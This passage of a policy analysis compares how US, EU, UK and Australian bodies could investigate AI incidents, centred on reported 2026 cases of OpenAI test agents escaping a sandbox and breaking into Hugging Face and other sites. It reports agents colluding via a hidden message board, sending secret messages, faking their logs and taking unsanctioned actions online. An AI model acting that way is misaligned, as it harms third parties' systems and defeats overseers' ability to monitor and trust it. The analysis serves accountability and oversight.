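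These export controls can apply inside a US laboratory, because the rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, with exceptions that include permanent residents. A developer may therefore need a licence before some of its engineers can work on a controlled model. It is less clear how far a control affects customers abroad who use a model on American servers without receiving a copy. The Commerce Department has traditionally distinguished between exporting software and letting someone use it remotely, and much depends on the wording of the particular control.

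Companies have limited means of resisting. They can apply for a licence or ask the department to reconsider, but Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on challenging agencies in court. The department can restrict a company's product without first proving to a judge that the company did anything wrong, which alarms developers but may appeal to an official who wants to act quickly.

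Export controls, however, are poorly suited to a runaway agent. They govern who may receive a technology, and OpenAI's agents were running on the company's own computers during a test. A licence requirement would not have made the sandbox more secure or revealed the intrusion sooner. It might matter if an agent copied a controlled model's weights to a server abroad. The government can impose civil penalties for an unlicensed export without proving intent, so the developer could be liable for what the agent did.

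## Who would establish the cause of an incident?

The officials who can compel answers mostly look for fault. An attorney general asks whether a company misled people, and a prosecutor asks whether someone meant to break in. Neither has to work out why OpenAI's engineers let a suspicious test continue, unless the answer helps prove a violation. Other developers need to know why, because their own staff could make the same mistake.

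Looking for fault can also make the cause harder to find. An engineer who expects a lawsuit has good reason to say as little as possible, and the company's lawyers will probably advise this. If the company settles, the inquiry may stop before anyone understands what went wrong. Aviation deals with this by having a separate agency look for causes.

### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

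The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It does not need a complaint or suspicion of wrongdoing to start an investigation. Airlines must tell it immediately about any accident and about certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody was hurt.

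The rules list these incidents, so a pilot does not have to judge whether a fire was serious enough to report. A similar list for AI might include an agent reaching the internet without permission, which OpenAI's staff saw in May.

After a crash, the airline must preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders. Investigators can enter the site, inspect company records and subpoena witnesses. Their inquiry normally takes priority over those of other federal agencies, unless the US Attorney General decides that the crash may have been a deliberate crime.

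The NTSB also lets the airline, the manufacturer and the unions join an investigation as "parties" that supply engineers, but it bars their lawyers and insurers. The NTSB sets the scope and writes the conclusions, and it can restrict or remove a party that breaks the rules.

The NTSB's final report gives a probable cause and public recommendations. The agency does not decide who is legally liable. Congress has barred the use of the agency's conclusions in lawsuits for damages, but lawyers can still use the facts its investigators collect. Nobody has to follow the recommendations, but the Transportation Department must answer those addressed to it within 90 days.

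In January 2024, for example, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, grounded similar aircraft the next day, and the Justice Department later opened a criminal investigation. The NTSB reported within about a month that four bolts appeared to have been missing when the aircraft left Boeing's factory. Although the NTSB avoids questions of liability, 17 months after the accident it attributed the blowout to Boeing's inadequate training and supervision of factory workers and to weak FAA oversight.

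Unlike a crash investigator, someone investigating an AI incident could rerun the test many times, changing one condition at a time, if the developer has kept the model's weights and a copy of the test environment. That could show, for example, whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if they couldn't communicate with each other.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Outsiders notice a plane crash, but an agent can leave its sandbox without any of them knowing. The agent may have altered the logs, and the reasoning it writes down may not reveal why it acted. There may also be too many incidents to investigate each one, since OpenAI allegedly told California about more than 80 losses of control. The NTSB already chooses which road crashes to examine, and an AI board would have to choose too.

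A board's published findings would also help legislators. Ziosi and colleagues, writing about California's AI law, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A detailed account of what went wrong inside a company would give legislators better evidence than the company's summary.

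### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried something similar for cybersecurity. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work the following year inside the Department of Homeland Security. Its members came from government and private companies, and many were security specialists with other full-time jobs.

Its most important report concerned a 2023 break-in at Microsoft, in which Chinese hackers read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained a key that let them into customers' accounts. After repeated questions from the board, the company corrected this explanation in March 2024 because it had found no evidence for an important part of it. The board concluded that the break-in was preventable and criticised Microsoft's security culture.

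Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, but the board had no subpoena power, so a less willing company could have refused to answer. Congress did not act on the department's request to grant the board that power. The board also had members from the industry it examined, who had to step aside from cases involving their employers or competitors.

In January 2025, the new administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was then investigating Chinese break-ins at US telephone companies. The administration didn't need approval from Congress to dismiss the board's members because an executive order had created it. The board does not appear to have published anything since. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face 18 months after the dismissals, no federal body was responsible for investigating the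 cause.

### The investigations that companies ran themselves

Most of what is known about the cause of the July intrusion comes from three accounts. Hugging Face reconstructed the intruder's actions from its own systems, but it could not see the agents' reasoning or what OpenAI's staff were doing. OpenAI could see both, but it was investigating its own failure and faced possible lawsuits. The third account came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may not be trustworthy. OpenAI invited them to investigate and gave them access to its records.

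The reviewers examined activity from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, though other coverage gave the period as 7 to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated the incident and fixed the problems.

The reviewers' main findings therefore concern the agents. About 1,200 agents found the unauthorised message board, and more than half of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers also documented the agents' secret messages and faked logs, and warned that future AI systems might be able to outsmart their developers.

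These findings suggest that when a developer runs many agents at once, agents in supposedly separate tests can find one another and work together, so the developer cannot judge the danger by testing one agent at a time. They also show that an agent's own log is poor evidence of what it did.

The review could not explain why people failed to stop the agents, because it did not cover the company's response. The 18 days it examined included the agents' activity on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff's decision to let the test continue was part of that response. The period also excluded two events in May: irregular activity that OpenAI noticed at the time, and an incident uncovered by Reuters in September, in which OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website.

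An accident investigator would spend much of the inquiry on these omissions. In the Boeing case, the panel came off because bolts were missing, and nobody had replaced them because of failures in training and supervision. The METR and Redwood review largely covers the immediate cause of the incident. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records that might show the underlying causes, but Mission Local reported that they had received little.

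There is still a good case for inviting outside investigators. The review appeared on 26 August, about six weeks after the intrusion ended. The reviewers already understood the agents, whereas a government agency would first have had to hire people who did. OpenAI could also give the reviewers access without waiting for a court to decide what it had to hand over. They published findings that embarrassed the company, and they disclosed their terms, so readers could tell which questions they had agreed not to ask.

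Critics of company-run investigations say that developers have a conflict of interest, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. A company that controls the inquiry can invite reviewers only after incidents that are already public, and it can choose reviewers it expects to be sympathetic. Research groups need access to future models for their work, which gives them a reason to accept narrow terms. There is no evidence that this influenced METR's or Redwood's conclusions, but a public investigator with its own legal powers would not face that risk.

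In a compromise modeled on the NTSB's party system, the developer's engineers and invited specialists could do much of the technical work while a public body decided the scope and the dates. If OpenAI had been only a party to the inquiry, it could not have excluded its own response.

### Federal bodies with expertise but little power

The federal government employs people who could investigate an AI incident, but most of them work for bodies that cannot make a developer cooperate.

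The best known is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it has since taken its current name. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted this June that Congress had never formally authorised it. The center works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind voluntarily, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It may learn a great deal this way, but a developer can end the arrangement if it does not want to answer the center's questions.

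The National Security Agency (NSA) has its own Super Intelligence Security Center. This appears to be the renamed AI Security Center, which Congress wrote into law in the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2025. Its staff know how skilled attackers operate, which would help them analyse an intrusion by an AI agent. But they too need a developer's consent to examine its model.

The government's review of models before release also gives neither center a way to insist. Executive Order 14409 made that review voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Warner and four other Democratic senators complained in August that the administration's standards for judging a model's national security risk were opaque.

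The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has slightly more power, because it can issue subpoenas to identify the owners of vulnerable computer systems. Once CIRCIA, the critical-infrastructure reporting law, is in force, CISA will also be able to subpoena companies it believes have failed to report an incident. Neither power would let it demand that a developer explain why a model attacked someone else's system. CISA wrote the October guidance on incidents with CAISSI and the NSA center, but developers are also free to ignore that guidance.

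President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has more political weight. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is also the Director of National Intelligence, and Lau and colleagues list FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as one of its three vice chairs. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, but an assessment that broad is unlikely to establish the cause of any one incident. Because Trump set up the Force without a statute, it has no subpoena power of its own.

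Ferguson's role could make companies less candid. The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so a developer that explains its mistakes to the Force may be explaining them to the head of an agency that could sue it. Aviation has some of the same problem, because FAA staff take part in NTSB investigations and the FAA can act on what they learn, but the FAA does not help run those investigations. Ferguson's role also has an advantage, because the FTC can demand records that the Force can only request, provided the demand serves a consumer-protection inquiry.

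Some members of Congress want to look for causes themselves. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members from both parties. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community to assess what happened and inform Congress. A caucus is an informal group that cannot compel evidence, so it will have to rely on information people give voluntarily.

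### What the bills in Congress would change

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. The table compares the main proposals, including a draft by Anthropic and an outline of a bill that its sponsors have not yet introduced.

| Proposal | Reporting | Who would investigate or check | Power to halt a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers report critical safety incidents, including loss of control | Licensed private organisations assess the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Replaces the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois |
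| FRONTIER Act, November redraft | Developers report more kinds of incident | Adds audits of AI systems that help to build new models | No change reported | Overrides only weaker state laws |
| Senator Warner's bill | Voluntary reports to NIST | A new board designs tests and best practices | No direct power; fines for releasing a model without giving the NSA access | None in the section on testing models |
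| Senator Markey's bill | Voluntary, anonymised reports of near-misses | A five-member board with subpoena power | None | None apparent, as the board would make no rules |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The Commerce Department can ask a federal court | Overrides some state laws, including California's SB 53 |
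| SAFE AI Act outline | Developers report incidents | Outside reviewers check developers' work | Emergency federal authority if the danger is serious and immediate | States can adopt stronger rules |

Only Senator Edward Markey's bill would create something close to an accident board. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes an independent body that would examine technical and organisational causes, then publish its findings and recommendations. The president would appoint its members, subject to Senate confirmation. Unlike the Cyber Safety Review Board, it would be established by statute and could subpoena witnesses.

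The board could also look at near-misses and at failures of government oversight. Its anonymous reporting system resembles one NASA has run for pilots and air traffic controllers since the 1970s. Such reports would help investigators spot weaknesses that several developers share, although anonymous reports may be hard to follow up.

The main weakness of Markey's bill is its focus on cybersecurity. The board would investigate major incidents on federal civilian systems and other systems, particularly those supporting critical infrastructure. An attack on a power company would clearly qualify, but an attack on Hugging Face might not. It is even less clear that the board could investigate an agent that removed its developer's safety monitor without attacking anyone. The published descriptions mention no duty to notify the board, so it might learn only of incidents that are already public. Markey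 has introduced the bill, but no committee vote has been reported.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stronger on reporting. It counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, whereas California's law also requires death or injury. The July intrusion would have qualified under the bill. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer might have to report even an agent that visited the wrong website. That would give officials a fuller picture but could also overwhelm them with minor cases.

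Its strictest duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A "very large" developer has taken in more than $5 billion over three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A "large" developer needs only $50 million in revenue but at least $1 billion in AI spending. This could cover a laboratory that spends heavily before it has much to sell, and that would not count as large under California's $500 million revenue threshold.

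Large developers would need an independent audit every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. Licensed private organisations would also assess whether very large developers' safeguards are adequate. These organisations could lose their licences if the models they verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix.

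The threat of losing its licence should encourage an assessor to work carefully. But it would make the assessor a poor choice to investigate an incident involving a system it had assessed, because finding a serious flaw could show that its earlier assessment was wrong. Aircraft accident boards avoid this conflict of interest because they have not previously approved the aircraft they investigate.

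Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government could impose civil or criminal penalties on a company that refused. The bill uses the same casualty and loss thresholds for catastrophic risk as SB 53, so officials would probably have struggled to use this power in July.

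The biggest dispute is over state laws. The July bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, lists Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, among the groups that quickly challenged this restriction. The bill's supporters argue that uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Uniform standards would be simpler for developers, but if the federal agency enforced its law weakly, California could no longer use SB 53 to make up for it.

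Industry groups had a different objection to the June draft. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, generally supported the effort but warned in a story carried by ArcaMax that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. Auditors would need to see sensitive material, so the bill's rules for handling it are very important.

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Lori Trahan, his Democratic co-author, has since been redrafting the bill to widen incident reporting and leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. Without his support,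 Trahan could write a stricter bill, but she could have more trouble finding the Republican votes to pass it.

Warner introduced his bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would require developers to give the NSA center a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to do so would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day.

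This would help the government find dangerous skills before customers could use them. But the July agents were in an internal test, so a rule tied to release might have come too late. Sharing weights also creates another place to steal them from. The bill's broad definition of a safety incident covers any event that materially increases the risk of endangering people or property, but reporting one is voluntary. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026) recorded the bill as referred to the Senate Commerce Committee, and no later action is reported.

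Anthropic circulated its draft to a few congressional offices in October. Under it, the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if catastrophic harm, meeting SB 53's numerical thresholds, was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. Safety advocates complained that this was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are now.

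Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the threshold is so high that Commerce might have little time left to act once it had enough evidence. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would change the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. No member of Congress is reported to have introduced the draft.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Two Democrats and a Republican announced its outline on 19 November and are still asking experts for advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their plan to let states go further addresses the main criticism of the July FRONTIER Act, but it will disappoint companies that want one set of rules for the whole country. The emergency power is hard to judge until the sponsors define a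 "serious and immediate danger".

Two narrower House bills deal with reporting and shutdowns. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would give developers seven days from discovery to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* lists attempts to evade human oversight among the reportable events. For the most serious incidents, Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours. Developers could file a first report and add details later, so they could report an incident before their engineers understand it. But the published summary does not identify anyone responsible for investigating the cause.

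Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to limit, suspend or shut down a model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists triggers that do not require physical harm, such as a model subverting its monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. The response would have to be proportionate, so officials might start by disabling one capability. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and records, and officials could inspect the developer's premises and carry out forensic reviews to check that it had obeyed the order.

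Those reviews could produce useful evidence about the cause, although that is not their main purpose. But the bill applies only to systems that are available to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year. A model still in testing earns nothing, so the bill may not cover the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

These bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' Senate majority at 56 to 44, so most bills will still need at least four Republican votes to pass the Senate.

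The new Democratic majority in the House can investigate without passing a law, and Democrats have signalled that they will look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, which could examine the technical, commercial and security questions together. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. If they succeed, several committees may each investigate part of an incident, with none responsible for explaining all of it.

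## What would governments outside the United States do?

In the European Union, one regulator can receive incident reports, demand records, examine a model and fine its developer. No US body has all these powers. OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face intrusion almost as soon as it discovered its role, although lawyers disagree about whether the law required this. Britain and Australia have no comparable law for AI developers. China sets much shorter reporting deadlines than the EU, but its rules cover cyber incidents in general.

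### The European reporting duty

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the European market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it.

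A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European definition of a reportable incident includes much less severe events than California's law, under which most kinds of incident must involve injury, death or catastrophic loss. A developer in Europe could have to report serious damage to one company's property even if nobody was hurt.

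The Act doesn't specify how many days amount to undue delay, but a Code of Practice completed in July 2025 does. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

| What the incident led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights | 5 days |
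| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events and the root cause, neither of which California asks developers to explain in detail. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission can still investigate what the report describes.

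artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out a separate duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that assesses loan applications. They report to a national market surveillance authority instead of the AI Office. They normally have 15 days, but only 10 if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is disrupted. The Commission's draft guidance takes a broad view of causation, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. If an AI system analyses a patient's test wrongly and a doctor relies on the result, the provider may have to report the harm even though the doctor made the final decision.

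The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so Article 73 has little practical effect yet. Article 73 probably wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's hacking test anyway, because the test was not a use the Act classifies as high-risk.

### Does the Act cover an internal test?

The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the model mainly responsible for the July intrusion was an internal research model that OpenAI had never released. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, also excludes models used only for such work.

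Küsters, who works at the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, concludes from this in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules. He observes that developers run their most demanding tests before release. If he is right, developers have no duty to report at the stage when they know least about what a model will do.

The strongest argument against his conclusion is that the test did not involve only the unreleased model. OpenAI said it also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which the European Digital SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology companies, describes as a released product available in Europe. The exemption covers testing before a model reaches the market, so it seems unlikely to cover a test of a model that customers were already using, even if the test version had fewer safeguards.

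A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. In the official's view, this happened with Hugging Face.

This makes practical sense, because the reason for exempting a laboratory experiment disappears once the experiment damages someone else's computers. But the exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether the model has reached the market, and it has no provision for models that escape. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* mentions an exception for tests under real-world conditions. That exception seems to be meant for planned trials outside the laboratory, so a court might hesitate to extend it to an accident. The Commission could argue instead that breaking into another company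 is not a "testing activity", whatever the agents were supposed to be doing.

The Act's introductory text also supports the Commission's position. One passage, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for a report when the "development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. Courts use such passages to interpret a law, but the passages cannot create a duty that the law itself excludes.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The role of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this could happen. If the unreleased model had carried out the same attack alone, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting it, even though the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same. Küsters suggests that the Commission could fix this through the code, new guidance or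 a dedicated reporting mechanism for pre-release tests. Guidance would be quickest, but if a court reads the exemption broadly, only an amendment to the Act would be enough.

### Which deadline applied in July?

The code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the intrusion best. OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face on 20 July, so it had until 25 July to file a first report. On 23 July a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had notified it (EFE, *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). Commission officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before disclosing them publicly (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). If so, the Commission knew by 21 July, and OpenAI easily met the deadline.

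OpenAI may have had an earlier deadline of 10 July, three days before the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. That deadline applied if the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal package service, which responders found on 5 July, was a serious cybersecurity breach under the code. OpenAI could reply that the research exemption covers an agent misusing an internal service during a test. This argument is more convincing here than for the attack on Hugging Face, because nothing outside the company had yet suffered obvious harm.

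The intrusion fits the code better than it fits the Act's own list of harms. Nobody died, and a website for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. The agents took private code, which could count as "serious harm to property", but Hugging Face has reported no large loss. A developer that had not signed the code could therefore argue that a break-in with limited damage is not a serious incident. Meta, whose models also hacked real systems this year, declined to sign the code in 2025.

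Two other cases show how uncertain the lower limit is. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), an EFE story, reports that four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Some of the agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but wouldn't say when the report arrived.

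The other case involved RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent researchers say OpenAI's agents targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI says its agents used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they tried to exploit the flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that the company had filed no formal report on either RubyGems or the German wiki. The claim about the wiki conflicts with the Commission's statement 11 days earlier. The Commission's statement is the better evidence because the Commission was the recipient of the report.

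Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is defensible in the RubyGems case if the agents did no damage. But if a developer reports only completed attacks, the regulator won't learn about failed ones, which may be the best warning that the developer's agents are escaping. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's agents were probing other people's systems two months before they broke into Hugging Face.

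### What the Commission can do

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over documents and any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for false or incomplete answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can make a request without first showing that the company did anything wrong.

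If the answers are not good enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The Commission can demand to use the model through its ordinary interface or, if necessary, to see its source code. A panel of scientists that advises the AI Office can also prompt an evaluation by issuing a formal alert about a systemic risk.

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission does not need a judge's permission, though the provider can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. This power is more direct than any held by the US agencies discussed above, except the Commerce Department's control over exports.

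The fine for a general-purpose model provider can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's AI law. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the substantive rules, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order. The 7% maximum mentioned in some press reports applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

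These powers are better suited to models on sale than to experiments. An order to withdraw a model from the European market would not stop its developer from testing it in San Francisco. An order to reduce a systemic risk might cover the test, but the company would probably argue that the research exemption applies. The same dispute could delay an evaluation, because the Commission would first have to establish that the unreleased model was a general-purpose model under the Act.

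Staffing is another limit. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. They have to follow every developer of advanced models operating in Europe, and each company can probably assign more engineers to an incident than the office can.

### The Commission's questions since August

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent questions to developers of some of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. It also sent separate requests about training data and copyright to more than 30 companies. Euractiv says a company that doesn't answer can expect a second request,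 and a fine if it doesn't answer that one.

On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss loss of control and how far people can monitor AI models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. According to Constantin (2026), who relays the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

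On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. In an interview covered by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained that the companies had been filing incident reports but the Commission did not have complete information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, and which incidents had happened in Europe. It had learned of some cases from the press.

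Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Anthropic's experience supports her claim. According to Hardwareluxx, the company found the three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems only after searching more than 140,000 past evaluation runs. A reporting deadline would not have made it search those runs, but the Commission can now ask companies how they monitor their agents.

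The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

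The Commission would have a stronger case on poor risk assessment than on late reporting, because OpenAI appears to have reported the Hugging Face intrusion promptly. The Commission would still have to overcome the research exemption, and OpenAI could argue that a regulator whose powers began on 2 August should not fine it for what happened in July. Bringing a case would also be politically difficult, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and these would be the first such proceedings under the Act.

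### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute has experts who can test frontier models, but it has no statutory powers. It is part of a government department and tests models by agreement with their developers. It cannot demand a company's logs, order changes to a sandbox or fine a developer that refuses to cooperate. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is in much the same position.

Other British regulators do have legal powers, each for a particular purpose. The data protection regulator can demand information and impose fines, and organisations must normally tell it about a risky breach of personal data within 72 hours. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company for misleading consumers without first going to court. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces online safety law. It recently fined the provider of a pornography website £730,000 for offences including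 failure to answer an information request, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

If escaped agents broke into a British company and copied its customers' records, the data protection regulator could investigate. If they took source code and no personal data, as they appear to have done at Hugging Face, the regulator would have much less reason to act. The police could look into a hacking offence, but they would face the same difficulty over intent as American prosecutors.

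British ministers have promised a law on the most powerful models since 2024, but had not introduced one by September. That month Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A single regulator would at least give developers and victims an obvious place to report an incident. Keeping the AI Security Institute's testing separate from enforcement would help, since developers may share less with evaluators who can fine them.

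The institute had its own incident in July, when agents took unsanctioned actions online during tests it ran. No British law specifically requires AI evaluators, whether companies or government bodies, to report such an event. In her speech to the EU's scientific panel, Virkkunen included independent evaluators among the organisations that had lost control of agents.

This is a good argument for applying any reporting duty to whoever runs the test, not just to the company that trained the model. An overseer needs to test a model on realistic tasks, sometimes with its safeguards removed, so the overseer runs many of the same risks as the developer. The AI Office will face these risks too if it uses its power to evaluate models. When an overseer's test goes wrong, an outside body should investigate.

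### Australia

In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

Most of that delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, so a stricter reporting deadline would not have removed it. But even if OpenAI discovered the breach on the last day of August, it took another 10 days to tell the government, twice as long as Europe's code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI may have needed some of this time to check its findings, though it could have sent a short warning first.

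Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI disclosed a hack of another Australian government website on 2 October. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. Australian committees can summon witnesses but can do little to enforce a summons against someone overseas, so OpenAI can largely decide how much to tell them.

No Australian duty to notify appears to have applied to OpenAI. The main candidates all place the duty elsewhere:

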